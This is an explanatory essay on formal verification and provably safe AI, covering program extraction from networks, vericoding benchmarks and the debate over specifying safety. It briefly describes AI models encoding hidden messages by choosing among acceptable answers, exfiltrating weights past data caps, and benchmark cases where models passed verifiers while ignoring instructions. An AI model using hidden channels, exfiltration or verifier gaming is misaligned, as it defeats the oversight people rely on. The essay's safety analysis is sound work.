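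MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks on short lists of numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and there were 19 that neither solved. Michaud and colleagues had already removed any task that their networks could not learn perfectly. They counted a task as solved if the program passed every test, without proving it correct, although a short program is much easier to prove correct than a network.

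The method would need changes to work on larger networks. It decides which group of states represents which bits by trying every possible assignment, and there are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. It also works only if the states fall into clean groups, which is more likely for arithmetic than for translating a novel.

### Proofs from partial understanding

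Understanding a network can help prove things about it even if nobody can turn the whole network into code. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) set out to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs for a transformer with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest of several numbers.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but there are about 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each additional number in the list multiplies the total by 64. A shorter proof uses the explanation that the network attends most to the largest number and copies that number to the output. Checking these two steps separately avoids going through every list.

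The proof has to assume that anything the explanation leaves out lowers the network's accuracy as much as possible. A rough explanation therefore gives a short proof, but only of a low accuracy. Adding detail raises the proven accuracy but lengthens the proof. A more faithful explanation can both raise the proven accuracy and shorten the proof, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations of networks.

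Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle is that small, patternless errors accumulate. Suppose 100 unexplained details of the weights can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 1. Errors also build up from one step of the calculation to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, but such estimates would not be guarantees. The transformer they studied lacked the layers of ordinary neurons that make up much of a real language model.

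A network with fewer connections is easier to explain. In its 2025 work on sparse circuits, OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, then removed every part that a given task did not need. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit had only a handful of parts, and people can read it almost like code. It detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies this information to the end of the text.

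Restricting a network to sparse weights makes its circuits easier to find but does not guarantee what they do. OpenAI confirmed its explanations by experiment and did not prove them. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and OpenAI struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Writing the code and the proof together

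An AI can also write a program from scratch, without anyone examining its weights. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this task "vericoding" when the AI is given a formal specification and has to write both the code and a proof that the code meets it. For example, one specification requires a function that takes two binary numbers, each written as a list of bits, and returns their sum in the same form. The AI can use any method of addition. If the proof checker rejects its answer, the AI sees the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in total.

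Two of the benchmark's three languages, Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust), leave much of the proof to an automatic solver. In the third, Lean, the model has to direct the proof itself.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Rust (Verus) | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

Tegmark, one of the benchmark's creators, gives the higher figures in *Provably Safe AI*. He also says success at proving existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year, but the 68% is for one model and the 96% is for several combined. The best single model reached 89%.

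The proofs for some of the solved tasks also showed less than intended. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of these tasks, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language.

The low scores of 2025 were probably due in large part to how the models were run. Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised. With a setup close to the original and reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, compared with 22.5% for GPT-5 in the original tests. When GPT-5.4 could reason before answering, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, with up to 50 calls to the model per task, it solved 95.0%.

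Other tasks were harder. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), which uses classical algorithms, the success rate in Lean was only 7.8%, even after 15 rounds of repairs. Some models produced solutions that passed the verifier but ignored the instructions. Excluding these lowered Gemini 3 Flash's result in Dafny by about 15%.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 whole software projects. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Every model failed on the same ten projects, whether or not the agents were given the code. The unproved specifications often depended on invariants that the agents had not found, like those the Core i7 team had to find by hand.

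In five cases, an agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, less efficient one. It then proved all 250 specifications, whereas agents working with the original code proved 201. Chip designers rarely accepted slower circuits to make functional proofs easier, but an AI that writes both the code and the proof can make this trade-off by itself.

Newer models can cheaply prove existing code correct. On VeriContest, a May 2026 benchmark of programming competition problems in Rust, GPT-5.5 produced an accepted proof on its first attempt for only 13.95% of problems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 programs correct by October, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. Their company, Asymptotic, was testing its own tool, which uses Lean instead of Verus and allows up to 40 checks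 per theorem. But under the benchmark's own Verus protocol, Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs.

Specifications remain harder to produce than code. When given the problems' descriptions, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of them on its first attempt but a correct specification for only 48%. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) presents a system that writes the specification, code and proof from an English description. The system succeeded on 80.0% of the cases in one benchmark, whose descriptions already named the functions and the data they use, and on 44.5% and 58.7% in two others.

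### How much of what a network knows can be written down?

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on how much of a network's knowledge can become code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that cats can't write code, but people can write a modest fraction of their knowledge as programs. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so a superintelligent AI could turn much more of what it knows into code. If Yoshua Bengio discovered a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, he would write down the algorithm for others to verify rather than steer the rocket himself.

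The Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities that scientists drew up in 2025, gives face recognition as a counterexample. People can write out an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not for recognising their mother's face. More intelligence doesn't seem to help, because a brilliant engineer can't explain how to recognise a face much better than a child can. Rocket steering follows known equations and has a measurable target, whereas nobody has reduced face recognition to comparable rules.

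Tegmark could reply that an AI could read its own weights, whereas people cannot inspect their own neurons, but access to the weights is not enough. Anyone can copy a network into Python, multiplication by multiplication, and the resulting program is as hard to verify as the network. The conjecture requires a program whose structure a proof can use, and there may be no such program for recognizing faces.

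The vericoding results show that newer AI systems can write more verified code, but not that they can turn a larger share of what they know into code. Suppose one model has 1,000 skills and can write 300 of them as code, while its successor has 10,000 and can write 2,000. The number of skills that can be written as code would grow almost sevenfold, but the share would fall from 30% to 20%.

The evidence also comes from tasks that suit the conjecture. The vericoding tasks all came with formal specifications, Michaud and colleagues favoured tasks with known algorithms, and Bastani and colleagues gave their decision tree the position of the ball. A fair test, which none of these studies ran, would use tasks that networks do far better than hand-written programs, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech. It would measure whether more capable models get closer to matching those networks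 with conventional code that a verifier can handle.

If the conjecture fails for perception, developers could still verify the program that steers the rocket and use a network to find the space station in the camera image. The proof would then depend on an unverified network, as do proofs about guards that need a network to perceive other vehicles.

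## Can the safety properties people want from AI be specified at all?

Whether developers verify a network, guard it or translate it into code, someone first has to state formally what the result must satisfy. This is easy for a numerical limit, but nobody has a formal definition of harm. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification captures what people want or that the program will behave as expected in reality.

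### From a number to the open world

A limit on one output is the easiest property to state. For a network that controls a painkiller pump, the specification could be that the rate never exceeds 5 millilitres an hour. A final layer in the network can enforce this limit, but the limit protects the patient only if the drug has the expected strength. At 1 milligram per millilitre, the patient gets at most 5 milligrams an hour. If a nurse loads a bag that is ten times as strong, the pump can deliver 50 milligrams an hour and still meet the specification.

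A safety specification for a moving machine also needs a model of the machine's surroundings. Suppose a delivery drone must never be within 2 metres of a person. No controller can guarantee this, because someone may run at the drone faster than it can retreat. Engineers could require only that the drone never moves towards a person, but then it may hover in a runner's path. They could instead assume that people move at no more than 3 metres a second, but the guarantee fails when someone runs faster.

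Restrictions on data flow are also fairly easy to state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests using verified network equipment to prevent an AI agent from uploading more than a set amount of data. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, so uploading it under a cap of one gigabyte a day would take at least 1,000 days. But a cap on volume doesn't protect small, valuable data such as a 32-byte encryption key, which could leave on the first day. Data can also leave by a route the specification doesn't mention, as the Spectre attacks showed.

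RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes protecting models with one-way data links and with formally verified protocols between the parts of the data centre. A one-way link can stop all data from leaving an area, but a data centre that answers users' questions has to let the answers out.

Those answers could carry hidden messages. If 1,024 solutions are acceptable, the AI can convey 10 bits by choosing among them. Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI framework, suggests requiring the AI to prove that its solution is the only correct one. The AI can then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Developers can often make the solution unique, for example by asking for the first one in alphabetical order, but proving that no earlier one exists may be much harder than finding a solution.

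Correct perception is harder to specify because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A specification could instead use a program that draws street scenes, and require the network to answer "pedestrian" for every picture the program can draw with a person in it, over a stated range of poses, clothes and positions. This is precise, but it doesn't cover a real person who looks unlike anything the program draws, such as someone carrying a mattress. It also requires too much, because the program can draw a person hidden behind a van except for one elbow. Someone has to decide how much of a person must be visible, and the right answer may depend on how fast the car is moving.

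The broadest safety property people want is that a system does no harm anywhere. A reader of Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique of provably safe AI showed that this is difficult to specify even for ordinary software. Programmers can prove that a piece of C code never overruns its memory, and with better techniques they could prove that it does everything its specification requires. But suppose the program must also never damage another computer, and it sends a database server a sequence of ordinary queries that triggers an unknown flaw. To rule this out, a proof would have to cover the program's effects on every system it might reach, and the people writing the proof don't have the code for all those systems.

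Engineers can avoid this problem by specifying the database instead. If its developers prove that it behaves correctly whatever queries it receives, they do not have to foresee any attack. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* makes the same point, that proofs can block kinds of subversion nobody anticipated. Omohundro also describes the goal as protecting infrastructure against AI attacks. Specifying the target is a good answer for software that people can replace, but the reader's objection still applies to older systems without proofs, and Omohundro expects the transition to be dangerous. The objection also applies to human bodies, which are vulnerable and which nobody can replace with verified versions.

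### What can a proof about a model guarantee?

Dickson first objects to the proposals of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues on the grounds that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

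Dickson adds that proofs of physical safety would be extremely valuable for drones or self-driving cars even without powerful AI, so if such proofs were practical, some should already exist.

Ammann replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. It has to be a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. For example, a model that allows any temperature below 50 degrees is sound whether the real temperature is 20 or 49. A proof that holds for everything the model allows therefore also holds for everything that can really happen.

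Suppose engineers want to prove that a battery stays below 60 degrees. The surroundings never exceed 40 degrees, and charging heats the battery to at most 15 degrees above them, so it reaches at most 55 and the proof succeeds. If the engineers are unsure about the 15 and raise it to 25, they can be more confident that the model covers the real battery's behavior. But the upper limit is now 65 degrees, so the proof fails, even if the real battery never gets that hot.

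Ammann's reply therefore answers the claim that a guarantee needs a perfect model. But engineers still need measurements to show that their ranges are wide enough, and the ranges must also be narrow enough to allow a proof. In Ammann's own example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the example isn't evidence that a rough model can support a guarantee.

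Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather spend the time examining possible threats directly. Ammann's response, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, is true but does not show that proofs are worth the extra work. They are most useful when a complicated conclusion depends on a few assumptions that engineers can measure, such as how quickly a battery heats up. They add little if the assumptions are as doubtful as the conclusion.

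*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats a proof as good evidence only if the verified model matches the system that developers built and they can trace the proof's assumptions.

Ammann also wants to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup if observations depart from the model. A proof about a physical system always has conditions, and a monitor can check some of them. One critic replied that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee, but that would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional. The monitor also has to detect a problem while there is still time to act, which is possible with a battery that heats up too quickly and can be switched off, but not with a virus that has already spread.

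Another dispute concerns probabilities. Dickson finds an estimate that a DNA machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. Ammann calls this a false choice, because many kinds of guarantee lie between a rough estimate and certainty. A proven upper limit on the probability of a power cut could be very useful. But suppose the limit is one in a million if the model used in the proof is right, and the model has a 1% chance of being wrong. The overall limit is then just over 1%, and proving a lower limit within the model would hardly change it.

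Dickson also argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a proof could start. Omohundro replies that physicists know the fundamental laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have reliable simplified models, such as the design rules for semiconductors. Another participant in the discussion objects that engineers rarely derive such models from fundamental laws. For example, scientists have to measure how water freezes under high pressure because they can't predict it from quantum field theory alone. Omohundro is right that engineers can work safely with simplified models, but chip makers manufacture transistors to fit their rules, and no one does that with human cells.

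### A virus, a chatbot and a brain

Dickson's second objection is that the gravest threats are too complex to model. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a machine that makes DNA, and Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both took the proposal to require a proof that the DNA is harmless to people. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would require simulating it inside a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered two billion atoms and 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell, which is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

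Omohundro answers that the paper's proposal leaves it to people, such as a biosafety board, to decide which DNA is safe. They would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This property is as easy to state as a limit on a number, because the machine only has to compare sequences of letters. But it is much narrower than safety for humans. The board might approve something harmful, or someone might join several approved fragments into a virus. The machine also could not make any new sequence until the board had examined it, which would seriously hinder research.

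Ammann instead proposes testing every protein that a virus's genes encode. A program would check whether each one could help the virus enter a human cell by interacting with any of the proteins on the cell's surface. Each calculation would cover only a patch of the cell's membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann calls it too hard for current technology, but it shows that Dickson's simulation of a whole body is unnecessary, because proving that a virus cannot infect anyone does not require predicting an infected person's symptoms.

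A sequence that cannot enter a human cell on its own could still be harmful. Dickson notes that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, so the sequence would need no protein of its own to get in. A sequence could also harm people indirectly, for instance by destroying crops. Each additional kind of harm needs its own model, and someone has to think of that harm before modeling it.

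Misinformation is a harder case. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, and its effect depends on who reads it. Checking that every statement is true would not be enough, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Ammann largely concedes this point and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She recommends the approach for uses such as electricity grids and supply chains.

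This creates a tension in the proposal, because Ammann also wants to use it for AI systems that are too dangerous to talk to because they might manipulate people. A critic asked how anyone could specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology. Ammann's approach avoids the question by letting through only outputs, such as a power grid schedule, that pass a formal check. This could work, but only for tasks whose solutions someone can specify, which excludes much of what people now ask AI to do.

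The third objection is that the necessary measurements are missing. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The data took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct errors in the map. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replies that a model that works with ranges does not need complete measurements. Proving that a battery stays below 60 degrees does not require knowing the position of every atom in it. This is a good reply when small uncertainties stay small, but in a chaotic system they grow. If an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a metre after ten seconds and a kilometre after twenty, and the model then rules out almost nothing.

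Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chaotic systems. She suggests verifying a system's behavior over only a short period, then checking it again with fresh measurements or switching to a safe mode. For a controller with a reliable backup, it can be enough to prove that the backup could still take over after the next two steps. Short proofs would work for a machine that can stop safely, but a proof about a chatbot's next answer would not cover what happens a month later as a result of someone reading it.

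### The narrower programme

In these replies, Omohundro and Ammann defend a narrower claim than the one their critics attack. Omohundro agrees that direct proofs about a transformer's weights are unlikely to be practical. Instead, the network would have to supply a proof with each solution, and a gatekeeper would check the proof before the solution could affect the world.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that it can replace other work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to remain better than explicit software at many tasks. He also argues that an AI that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent, because someone can repeatedly ask it for the best action and have a robot carry it out. Omohundro could reply that a gatekeeper in front of the robot would still check every action, as long as people use the gatekeeper.

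Verified software around a model can be useful even if nobody can specify what the model should say. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project by researchers in London and Lausanne to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. To save time and memory, this software processes several requests together and reuses earlier calculations. The researchers want to prove that it still computes the intended function with these optimizations. They also want to prevent data from leaking between customers whose requests run on the same processor.

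Keystone's specification treats the model as a fixed calculation, so if the model produces dangerous advice, software that meets the specification will deliver that advice unchanged. ARIA, which funds the project through its Safeguarded AI programme, hopes that better modelling and verification will eventually let organisations use AI to control safety-critical systems.

### Turning English into a formula

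Even when people know what they want, they can easily write it down wrongly. Consider the sentence "After an alarm, the valve stays closed until an operator resets the system." Three possible translations are:

- At every moment when the alarm sounds, the valve is closed.
- Whenever the alarm sounds, the valve stays closed from then on until a reset, and a reset eventually happens.
- Whenever the alarm sounds, the valve stays closed from then on until a reset, or for ever if there is none.

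All three are easy to write in temporal logic, the standard language for properties that extend over time. If the alarm lasts one second, the first allows the valve to open in the next second. The second is the usual meaning of "until" in this logic, but a system violates it if the operator never arrives, even if the valve stays closed. The third is probably what the author meant. A tool can check that each formula is valid, but it can't determine which one the author wanted.

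Language models also have difficulty writing correct formal specifications. They usually produce valid formulas, so errors of meaning are the larger problem. On the VeriContest programming problems, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification about half as often as correct code. The descriptions of those competition problems are meant to be complete, whereas a request such as "do not mislead the user" leaves the model far more to guess.

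Ammann suggests using AI to find surprising consequences of a specification and show them to people. For the valve, the AI could show a run in which the alarm sounds once and nobody resets the system, and people would judge whether this is acceptable. The method helps when people can recognise a wrong answer on sight. It works less well for the effects of a new molecule, because experts may not know whether a proposed counterexample is dangerous.

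### How aviation handles an incomplete specification

Aviation regulators already face this problem. Developers of conventional aircraft software have to trace their code to written requirements, but no document can state the correct answer for every possible camera image given to a network that recognises runways.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for what it calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, for example daylight approaches with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. They must then show that their data represent those conditions, that the network performs well on data it has not seen, and that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they tested. The data partly serve as the specification, so a case missing from the data can also be missing from the requirements. The National Academies' *Machine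 Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for better tools to specify what such data must contain.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set out to write a joint standard, ARP6983, for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning.

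Showing through testing that failures are very rare requires a very large number of tests. If a network finds the runway in all 3,000 of a set of independent and representative test approaches, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in a billion, they would need about three billion approaches without a miss.

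Formal methods can supplement the tests. The aerospace company Collins worked with EASA to identify certification objectives that proofs could help meet, and tried the methods on a network that estimates how long a part will last. One such objective is stability, meaning that small disturbances in the input do not cause large changes in the estimate. Engineers can specify stability without knowing how long the part will actually last, so a proof of stability does not show that the estimate is right.
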